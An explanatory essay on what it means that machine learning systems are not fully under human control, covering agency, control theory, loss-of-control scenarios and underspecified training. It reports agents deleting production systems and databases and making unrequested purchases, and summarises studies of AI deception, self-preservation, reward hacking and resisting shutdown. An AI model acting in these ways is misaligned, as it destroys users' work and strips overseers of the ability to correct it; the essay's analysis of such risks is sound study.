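# What it means that machine learning systems are not fully under human control

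## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Machine learning systems are computer programs that get most of their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use them to score loan applicants, streaming services to choose what plays next, landlords to set rents, and software companies to do whole programming tasks. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote that such systems are "not fully under human control", but that this does not reduce people's responsibility.

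### Written rules and training

A programmer at a bank could write a rule by hand to refuse a loan to anyone who missed three payments in the past year, or whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. The computer then applies exactly that rule. If the rule leads the bank to treat somebody badly, a person can find the line in the code and change it. Somebody at the bank can probably also explain who chose the 40 per cent limit, and why.

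With machine learning, the designers instead choose the data, such as 200,000 past loans, with what the bank knew about each borrower at the start and whether the borrower repaid. They also choose an objective, a number that measures how well the program is doing, such as its average error in predicting who defaults. Finally, they choose a training procedure and a very flexible formula with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A common procedure starts with more or less random parameters. It then compares the formula's predictions with what happened and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these two steps many times.

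Let f(x; w) be the prediction for borrower x when the parameters have the values w, let y be what that borrower did, and let L be a measure of the error. Training searches for the w that minimizes the average of L(f(x; w), y) over the past loans. This objective includes no rule about missed payments or income. No person writes the resulting prediction rule, which is encoded in the values of w.

The designers still have a lot of influence, but most of it is indirect. To change how the system treats a group of applicants, they typically change the data or the objective, train again, and check whether the result is better. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, they don't need to supply examples of right answers. They write a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and training favours whatever actions bring a high score. Chan and colleagues cite DreamerV3,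 which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human play to copy. Its designers supplied a general learning method and a goal, and the system learned how to reach the goal through training.

Designers here are the people or companies that build or train a system. Operators put it to use and give it tasks. If the bank bought its scoring model from another firm, it is an operator but not a designer. The people affected, such as the loan applicant, usually chose neither the system nor its objective. The same division applies to AI agents, a newer kind of system that today usually runs on a language model (a system trained to predict text). An agent's operator may be a single person. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that autonomously plans and acts to accomplish a user's goals,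 using tools and interacting with its environment. The paper does not count a program that only completes lines of code while somebody types.

### The sentence and its target

Chan and colleagues presented their paper in June 2023 at a Chicago conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers in that field had documented harm from algorithms in health care, finance, policing and recommendation. Much of that work looked at systems already in use, and Chan and colleagues, like others in the field, also wanted to anticipate harm. In their abstract, they call the lack of full human control an "increasingly evident fact", and they chose the word "agency" to draw attention to it.

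Chan and colleagues were responding to a view they call "somewhat prevalent", that an algorithm's developers fully control its behaviour. They cite Johnson and Verdicchio, who wrote in 2017 that what computers do is "in the control of the humans that design them", and Wieringa, who defined algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer" in a 2020 review of research on algorithmic accountability. Two quotations are weak evidence that a view is prevalent, and Wieringa's is more a definition than a statement about control. Chan and colleagues concede that the description is accurate for many purposes, but they object that it leaves out how trained systems respond to and interact with their surroundings, which can lead to outcomes that nobody foresaw.

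The bank's model shows why the complaint has some force. A trained model does run on instructions, but the ones people wrote mostly tell the computer how to multiply and add the parameters. Whether a given applicant gets the loan depends on the parameter values set during training.

With the word "fully", Chan and colleagues deny only that human control is complete. They can accept that a designer who can retrain a system, restrict it or take it off the market has considerable control over it. How much control people have, and which people have it, depends on what "control" means.

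### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Each characteristic comes in degrees. The definitions below paraphrase theirs, but the everyday examples are only illustrations.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Little of it | A lot of it |
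| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on the method | A tax calculator that follows published formulas | A video recommender whose only instruction is to increase viewing time |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | A credit score that a loan officer reads before deciding | Pricing software that changes the price on the website itself |
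| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective | A word processor | A game-playing program that has learned to maximise its score |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead | A spam filter that judges each message separately | An agent that works on a program for an hour, each step building on the last |

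Part of the inspiration is principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal, such as a company's owner, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager, without spelling out how to do it. The agent has different incentives and information from the principal. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent.

The paper's example is a literature review, a survey of the existing research on a subject. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, records what is relevant and edits the text, and can change course at any of these steps. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and would then search the literature on the internet and compile the review without the researcher stepping in. In 2023 the nearest real case was WebGPT,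 a language model that could browse the web, which the paper described as able to do this only "to some extent".

All four characteristics increase from the first way of working to the second. The researcher no longer specifies the method, and no person reviews the search results before the system writes the text. The whole run serves one objective, and what the system looks up in its tenth step can depend on what it found in the ninth. Chan and colleagues note that the user would not need "(or be able to)" specify which papers were relevant. The words in parentheses capture the core of the argument. Choosing the papers is tedious, but it is also how a researcher controls what the review concludes, so a system that takes over the choice also takes some of that control.

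The bank's credit model only partly fits the same list. Training determines its method and its objective is explicit, but it doesn't plan, and its impact is indirect if a loan officer makes the decision. Chan and colleagues treat such automated decision-making as closely related to their subject, which is systems that make decisions over long periods in open-ended surroundings. They expect many of the known harms of automated decision-making to carry over to these systems, which the public hardly used yet in 2023.

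### Autonomy, bugs, consciousness and blame

Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency. They use the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period, which corresponds mostly to directness of impact. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense, since they weld or lift all day without an operator. Chan and colleagues nevertheless hold that these robots "do not have agency", because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are supposed to make.

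The distinction is useful, but the reasoning behind it is a little loose. If agency comes in degrees, the robot should have a small amount, not none, and confinement to a factory is not one of the four characteristics. The first characteristic provides a better reason, since an engineer has typically specified the robot's movements in detail, leaving very little of the method open. A robot that learned its own way of gripping unfamiliar objects would have more agency even if it stayed in the factory.

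Chan and colleagues also set aside bugs. Earlier writers on accountability, including Nissenbaum in 1996 and Cooper and colleagues in 2022, had named bugs as one reason people may lack total control of a computer system. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mistakes because a system can do harm while working as its designers intended. Suppose the literature-review system leaves out nearly everything that is not free to read online. The code contains no error, since the designers asked for a well-supported review and relying on free papers is one way to produce it.

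In practice the distinction is less clear. Cooper and Nissenbaum's notion of a bug includes faulty modelling assumptions and poor performance, so one could call the missing papers a design bug. Real agent failures often mix the two as well. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that deleted files, and an agent from the coding platform Replit that erased databases. They list misread requests, lost context and an inability to spot mistakes among the usual causes of agent failures. These are performance defects, but they do this sort of damage because the agent was free to choose its next step and could carry it out directly.

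Agency in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. Goal-directedness is defined only by whether a system acts "as if" somebody had designed it for an objective, which an observer can judge from behaviour without deciding whether the system has experiences. Agency also implies nothing about moral responsibility. Chan and colleagues want corporations, developers and regulators to answer for harm, and compare this to an employer's liability for what employees do.

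### The forecast, three years on

In much of the paper, Chan and colleagues forecast that developers would build systems with more agency and that companies would deploy them. Their main reason was economic, since a system that needs less human intervention can do a task more cheaply and may find better solutions than a person would. They also pointed to military competition, scientific prestige, weak regulation, and the tendency of larger models to show abilities nobody had deliberately built in. They did not claim that vastly more agentic systems were close, but they expected more computing power and data to produce "appreciably more agentic" ones even without a technical breakthrough.

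There were good reasons for doubt in 2023. Language models planned badly and made things up. Raji and colleagues had argued a year earlier that deployed AI systems often do not work, and such failures might have discouraged companies. Chan and colleagues replied that hype and investment would outweigh the failures.

They were right about the technology. Products can now write a literature review from a topic alone. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, these systems retrieve papers, plan an outline and draft a review with citations, and are among the most mature tools for automated research. Experts who compared the output of one of them, *DeepSurvey* (2026), with human-written surveys preferred its overall quality in 83.3 per cent of cases. Invented and misattributed references are still a problem, though, and *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that no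 widely used system of this kind certifies that its reviews are free of them. Some designers have deliberately given control back to people. Co-STORM, for example, lets a person steer a discussion among several agents while the material is being gathered.

General-purpose agents are now in use too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used ones, using a test of agency based partly on Chan and colleagues' work. Companies released 24 of the 30, or gave them major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025. The most common advertised uses were research (12 agents), automating office processes such as sales and support (11), and operating websites to fill in forms, place orders or make bookings (7).

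People use agents most for programming. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts the total at over five million, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. An automated classifier estimated those hours from a small sample, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. But among people with personal accounts who used either ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1 per cent had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

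Human involvement has not declined to the same extent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Nearly half were software engineering. The data end in early 2026, and the company's own model classified the actions, often without information about what happened downstream. Still, the data suggest that underspecification has spread faster than directness of impact. People leave agents a great deal of freedom over method but often keep some say over what takes effect.

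The forecast has been least accurate about everyday errands. One of the 2023 examples was ACT-1, a system in development that was supposed to find and buy things online from a single text command. Agents that can do this now exist, but hardly anyone uses them for it. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, out of 320 million rides and deliveries in total. Uber's chief executive said that customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride. The low use still fits the economic argument, because an agent that calls a car saves someone less than a minute, far less than one that takes over a day of programming.

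## What is control, and how can people have only part of it?

A traveller who lets an agent order a car no longer picks the car or checks the price, but still gets to the airport if all goes well. The traveller has given up control in the sense of making the choices, but has kept it in the sense of getting the result they wanted. Arguments about whether people control machine learning systems often switch between these two senses. The word has a fairly exact meaning in engineering, so that is a good place to start.

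### Loops and responses

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with its setting, and switches the heating on or off. A minute later it measures again, and the new reading reflects the heating's effect. Engineers call this repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening a control loop. Without the repetition, a level of heating that suited the weather in October would leave the room too cold in December.

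The room can still get cold even when the loop works perfectly. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), explained why in 1956 with his law of requisite variety. A controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it has to cancel out.

Suppose a heater has three settings, the town has nine kinds of weather, and at any one setting each kind of weather produces a different room temperature. A given temperature can then occur at most once per setting, so at most three times. The nine kinds of weather must therefore produce at least three different temperatures, however the thermostat is programmed. Under the same assumption, D disturbances and R responses give at least D/R different outcomes. Choosing better among the existing responses can't reduce the number of outcomes below that limit, but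 adding responses can.

Strength and timing matter too. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however strong the heater. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a heater that is strong enough for the blizzard but has been set never to run at full power, perhaps to save fuel. Control therefore depends on the range of responses the system will actually use.

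Their business example is Klarna, a payments company that handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant in 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for staff. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. The company had learned very little from average speed about the range of problems the assistant could handle.

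### Setting goals and getting them

An account of human control has to include the person who chooses the thermostat's temperature. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the result is not "a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway. A lottery winner gets the desired result but has no control over it, because luck is not a reliable method. How reliable a method must be depends on the context, which makes the definition easy to apply to banks and governments as well as machines, but leaves room for dispute in borderline cases.

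They complain that earlier work discusses losing control of AI without first establishing what control is. Their own definition starts with what people want to achieve, and constraining a machine is only one way to achieve it. So people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, scientific journals now receive masses of low-quality papers written with AI. No AI system runs a journal as a result, but editors find it harder to achieve their goal of picking out good research.

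Control in this sense has four aspects, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a delivery company:

- **Goal-setting.** The company must be able to choose goals and to change them when they fail, for example by sending parcels another way when snow closes a road.
- **A working loop.** It must find out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out.
- **Requisite variety.** It needs enough trucks, drivers and alternative routes for the problems it is likely to meet.
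- **Aligned sub-goals.** What its drivers are trying to do must fit what the company is trying to do, at least where the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter.

Alignment often fails because people rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can earn the bonus by scanning a parcel there and then keeping it.

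Strengthening one aspect of control can also weaken another. Strict rules give more control over what drivers do but leave them fewer ways to respond when something goes wrong. Chin and colleagues cite the "control paradox" of Di Nucci, who argued in 2020 that more control in some areas tends to come with less in others. A bank gives up some control to gain more elsewhere when it replaces handwritten lending rules with a trained model. Nobody at the bank chooses the 40 per cent limit any more, but if the model is good, fewer loans go bad.

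### Whose control, and of what?

Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If a driver steals a loaded truck, the driver is in control and the company isn't. If the truck skids into a ditch, the driver has lost control of it, but the company can still deliver on time by sending another. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company loses control of its deliveries too.

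A person controls a goal if some available means would reliably achieve it. Goals form a hierarchy, and a person can control a large goal without controlling the smaller goals beneath it. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without being able to direct each sheep. We can therefore say whether a system is under human control only after specifying a person and a goal.

On this account, nobody has complete control, because no goal is certain to be reached, feedback loops break down, no system can counter every possible disturbance, and anyone who delegates gives up some power. The claim by Chan and colleagues that machine learning systems are "not fully under human control" is therefore true but not very informative, since people don't fully control delivery companies or sheep either. It becomes informative when it specifies who lacks control, over what, and by how much.

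### A lender, its model and an applicant

Take again the bank that buys its credit-scoring model from another firm. The case is imaginary, but the arrangement is ordinary.

| Who | Goal | Can sense | Can do | Where alignment may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Predict who will default | Errors on past loans | Change the data or the objective and retrain | Accuracy on old loans is only a proxy for what the bank wants |
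| Bank | Lend profitably and lawfully | Repayments, months or years later | Move the cut-off score, add rules, drop the model | A low default rate may hide good customers turned away |
| Loan officer | Decide each case sensibly | The score, the file, the applicant's account | Approve, refuse, refer, or overrule if the bank allows it | Targets for speed may discourage a closer look |
| Applicant | Get a loan on fair terms | The decision, perhaps some reasons | Correct errors, reduce debts, try another lender | The bank's interest in avoiding losses may conflict with the applicant's |

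The designer has a great deal of control over the model's average accuracy and much less over any one score. Nobody at the firm decided that this applicant should get 612 and her neighbour 655. After the firm sells the model, it may not learn how the bank uses it.

The bank has the most control over its loan book as a whole. Suppose 10,000 people apply. By moving the cut-off score, the bank can approve almost exactly 6,000 of them, and it can predict roughly how many will default, say 180. But it has not chosen which 6,000 to approve, beyond wanting those with the best scores. Which applicants are approved may hardly matter for the bank's profits, but it determines whether a particular person gets a loan.

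The bank also can't see all of the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly approves somebody, the missed payments eventually show up in the bank's records, but if it refuses somebody, the bank never sees whether that person would have repaid. Retraining on the bank's own loans therefore tends to correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. To find the mistaken refusals, the bank would have to lend to some people the model rejects or get data from elsewhere.

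A loan officer can sometimes supply information that the score may lack, such as that an applicant's income fell during parental leave and has since recovered. But permission to overrule the model is of little use to an officer who has five minutes per file. This is the same problem as the heater that never runs at full power, and it is one reason many writers ask for "meaningful" human control.

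The applicant probably has the least control. She can set a goal, but she has trouble finding an action that reliably achieves it. Ashby and Roger Conant argued in 1970 that a good controller needs a model of what it is trying to influence, and she has no model of how the score works. She doesn't know whether paying off a credit card would help. Trying another lender gives her another option, unless that lender uses the same software.

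Adopting the model can therefore increase the bank's control over its losses while reducing the loan officer's control over decisions. The total amount of control can also change. An applicant whom the old rules would have refused may gain from a more accurate score. If a recession makes past loans a poor guide to new ones, the designer, the bank and the applicant may all lose control.

### Literal orders and delegated judgment

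The loan officer can only request a score from the credit model, but people give an AI agent instructions, which raises the further problem of how it should interpret them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) starts from four types of control that Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive.

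- Under **explicit control**, the agent follows the words literally. It may delete the company's accounts, since that frees up space.
- Under **implicit control**, it applies common sense, so it keeps the accounts and removes duplicate files.
- Under **intention-based control**, it works from what the manager probably wants. If she needs room for Friday's video, it might move last year's footage to an archive.
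- Under **delegated control**, it doesn't wait for an order. It reorganises the drive whenever its model of the staff predicts that they would approve.

Yampolskiy sees a trade-off between safety and control. Literal obedience is dangerous, and sometimes impossible, since no system can obey the order "Disobey me". Each step away from literal obedience can prevent some foolish accidents, but it leaves more of the interpretation to the system. Under full delegation, the system no longer follows human commands.

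Uuk and colleagues add that nobody can fully control a system with some autonomy, because people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict. This is true of the individual actions, but people may still control the result. The delivery company cannot predict every turn its drivers will take, and doesn't need to. Likewise, the office manager doesn't need a list of files in advance if she can rely on the agent to keep everything important. The trade-off becomes serious when she cannot rely on that and would discover a mistake only after the files were gone.

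Control also depends on whose intentions the system follows. Uuk and colleagues note that a system that robustly pursues its developer's objectives may refuse a user's instructions. The developer then has more control and the user has less.

### From a deleted database to extinction

Much of the policy literature uses "loss of control" for outcomes far worse than a bad lending decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reserves the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separates these scenarios from today's cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. Some experts think loss-of-control scenarios could end in human extinction, while others find them implausible.

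In its much more modest applied sense, the term covers cases where a deployed system produces effects that its designers or operators did not choose and could not reliably foresee or stop in time, but that do not threaten humanity. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live version of the software that customers were using, and caused a 13-hour outage. People then restored the service, so the case falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

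Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer a scale that covers both ends, grading events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can contain fairly easily | An agent told only to find the cheapest option buys it without asking |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at very high cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
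| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent harm | Human extinction |

The purchase in the first row really happened, with OpenAI's agent Operator. The infrastructure case comes from a published scenario.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and its risks. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of the economic damage. Eight of those fell in the bounded grade, and four ended in extinction. The least damaging would cost about $30 billion.

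Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. All 12 scenarios in the review cost at least $30 billion, so they cannot show that $1.4 billion is the right threshold. The two axes are also less independent than they look, because both use the same dollar estimate. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact, and the grades are more useful for describing cases than for measuring them.

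Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They worry that a broad definition would lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the severe risk. But they also show that official wording can be broad. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers Operator's purchase. Stix and colleagues think the drafters meant something more serious, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the EU market.

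### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control varies in severity, and it can also be active or passive. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing the same, until they can no longer follow or reverse those decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on the active kind and covers the passive kind mostly in its discussion of human autonomy.

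The passive kind can happen even when the system behaves normally. Bollinger and colleagues describe how, as an agent proves useful to an organisation, staff check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over authority without meaning to. Their research draws on existing literature and 14 expert interviews, so it identifies a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. The same thing would happen at the imaginary bank if it kept the right to drop the credit model but dismissed everyone who could assess a loan without it.

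There is more experimental work on the active kind. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced a result that would carry over to real use. A study that scored "insufficient" on any of these could support only a verdict of "speculative".

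The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Six of the eight properties got the same verdict: strategic deception, agency, persuasion, self-preservation, reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that worked in training but is wrong in new conditions). The evidence on self-copying was speculative, with one study for and one against.

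The remaining property, situational awareness, means that a model can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, for example to recognise a test. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Different methods may explain part of this disagreement. Uuk and colleagues included questions about a model's knowledge of itself, which a model may answer correctly from memorised text. Of their verdicts, this one was also the most sensitive to how strictly they scored the studies.

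None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The systems they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so this verdict doesn't cover the latest technology. Uuk and colleagues also considered only AI systems that seek power without anyone having intended it, and left out passive and delegated loss of control. Their results are therefore evidence about severe, active loss of control, and almost no evidence about whether a bank has come to depend on a model it can no longer question.

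### Did people ever have control?

Some writers object that people cannot lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021) and discuss a broader version by Watson and Brezovec (2025). Watson and Brezovec argue that political systems and public debate follow their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but cannot command them. They recommend "attunement", meaning learning how the system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

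Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. Someone who observes a system, shapes its conditions and reliably gets the intended result is in control "imperfectly, but meaningfully". Without the word "control", it would be hard to describe the difference between a government that can partly steer its economy and one that cannot steer it at all.

I think the reply succeeds against the claim that control never exists, but the objection is still partly right about the word "loss". To say that somebody lost control, we have to compare what that person could reliably achieve before and after. A loan officer who used to make the decision and now reads out a score has lost some control. But if an applicant once faced an unexplained refusal from a bank manager and now faces one from a model, she may not have lost any, and it is more accurate to say she lacks control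 in both cases. The phrase "not fully under human control" avoids this problem because it implies nothing about the past.

### Does every failure count?

The definition by Chin and colleagues is broad. They regard some control as lost if any of the four aspects fails, and their examples range from a broken thermostat to the sinking of the Titanic. A critic could say that this makes "loss of control" an inflated term for things going wrong.

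"Reliably" does not mean "always", so a person can have control and still miss a goal on a particular occasion. If the bank expects 180 defaults among 6,000 loans and gets 185, its method is working as planned. But if it gets 600 and cannot explain why, it has lost some control over its losses.

The applied sense is narrower still, because it requires effects that nobody chose and that people could not reliably foresee or stop in time. A lender has not lost control in this sense if it deliberately refuses everyone from a certain district, or if it knows about a fault in its model for six months and leaves the model running. Both may be worse behaviour than an honest accident. Whether somebody deserves blame is a separate question, though many philosophers treat control as a condition of blame.

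A narrow definition of "loss of control" is still useful in some settings. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) restricts the term to catastrophic and existential risks because those need a different kind of emergency response. An agency that prepares for such events shouldn't be alerted every time an AI agent makes a minor mistake, such as buying the wrong groceries. The narrow definition suits that purpose, but other industries also use the term for events that people often recover from. Stix and colleagues found that in road safety it can mean that a car turns away from the driver's intended path, and in aviation that an aircraft departs from its flight path.

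Some cases are still hard to classify under the narrower wording. The bank knows that its model will wrongly refuse some people who would have repaid, and it has accepted the overall error rate, but nobody knows or chose which applicants those will be. If the mistakes fall at random, "loss of control" seems too strong, since any method of lending makes some. If they fall mainly on one group and the bank had no practical way to find out, "loss of control" fits. The bank had more control than it used if a simple test would have revealed the pattern and it never ran that test.

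## How does leaving the method to the system reduce its designers' control?

An objective such as "predict who will default" is compatible with many lending rules. Training a credit model produces one of them, partly for reasons unrelated to lending. The model can pass every test its designers run and still wrongly refuse applicants in a pattern that nobody will find without thinking to look for it.

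### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the designers of the bank's model hold back 10,000 old loans for testing. The loans all come from a town where people rarely change jobs unless they are laid off. In this simplified example, the borrowers who recently missed a payment are exactly the ones who recently changed jobs. The bank then opens a branch in a city where people often change jobs for better pay.

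| Group | Old loans | Old loans that defaulted | City applicants | City applicants who would default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment and new job | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| New job only | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Neither | 9,000 | 180 | 7,500 | 150 |

One possible rule refuses anyone who missed a payment, and another refuses anyone with a new job. On the old loans, the two rules refuse the same 1,000 people. Of those people, 400 repaid, and 180 of the people both rules accept defaulted, so both rules are 94.2 per cent accurate. In the city, the missed-payment rule is 95.9 per cent accurate, but the new-job rule is only 77.1 per cent accurate. The new-job rule refuses 1,940 people with clean records who would have repaid.

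Chance in training can decide which rule the bank gets. Let m be 1 if an applicant missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the applicant has a new job and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model computes the score am + bj, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 2. In the old loans, m and j are always equal, so the data can determine only the sum a + b. Say the best fit is a + b = 4.

A small change in weight a affects the error exactly as the same change in weight b does, because both always multiply the same number. Each training step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, so a − b keeps its starting value. If training starts at a = 3 and b = 0, it ends at a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, and an applicant with a new job and a clean record scores 0.5 and gets the loan. If it starts at a = 0 and b = 3, it ends at a = 0.5 and b = 3.5, and the bank refuses the same applicant.

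The starting values are usually random, so nobody has chosen between the two rules. Both rules would fit the data equally well even with another million loans from the same town.

### Underspecified training

The same thing happens in real systems, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Chan and colleagues cite this work when they use "underspecification" to mean giving a system a goal without a method, but the two ideas differ a little. Training can be underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense even when the designers have stated the goal exactly.

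Let F be the set of all models that the chosen formula can express, and let R(f) be the average error of model f on new cases from the same population as the training data. The near-equal models are then

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε},

where R_min is the lowest error in F and ε is a difference too small to matter. The usual test on held-back data checks only whether the trained model is in F*. That would be enough if all the models in F* behaved alike in use. In the lending example, F* contains both rules, each with an error of 5.8 per cent.

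Simple models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic using a textbook model with two unknowns: β, the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate is 0.25 if β is 1.25 and D is 1, and also if β is 0.3 and D is 20. But at the peak, about 2 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and more than half in the second. Although the model has exactly the right form and fits the early data perfectly, its forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

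A different kind of failure occurs when the training data favor the wrong method. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict cancer in the training images, so retraining on those images would tend to produce the same flaw. When training is underspecified, by contrast, retraining can make a flaw appear or disappear.

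D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). They confirmed that the models did about equally well on the ordinary test. Then they ran a stress test, which checks behaviour on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
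| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% accuracy on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% on average, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation between the model's gender associations and women's actual share of each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Detect diabetic eye disease | 10 | Nearly equal | A camera type absent from training: wider spread |
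| Predict acute kidney injury | 15 | Scores of 34.6 to 36.6 | Altered times of day and lab tests: lower and more scattered scores |
| Predict eye pressure from genes | 1,000 | Nearly equal for British patients | Patients classed as "non-British": much wider spread |

The kidney models also differed in one component of their design, and the genetic models differed in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they used. A genetic model's rank among British patients was almost unrelated to its rank among the other patients (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day, two kidney models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

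The evidence is stronger for eye disease than for skin conditions. The extra spread among the eye-disease models on the new camera is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), although it comes from only 287 images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten skin-condition models on four skin types and found a suspiciously wide spread on one type (p = 0.03). With four types, a result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in nine, and they call the analysis exploratory.

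All of these models are older than today's AI agents, so the figures do not apply to those agents. But the experiments probably understate the problem for the systems they covered, because they mostly varied only the seed, and designers also make many other choices for convenience, such as how fast the parameters change during training. A larger image model trained on much more data was more accurate, but its results on some stress tests still varied far more than its ordinary accuracy did.

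### When the target is a proxy

In the lending example, the objective was right, because the bank does want to know who will default. But designers often can't measure what they care about and have to use a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually put more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

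The best-known example in machine learning comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

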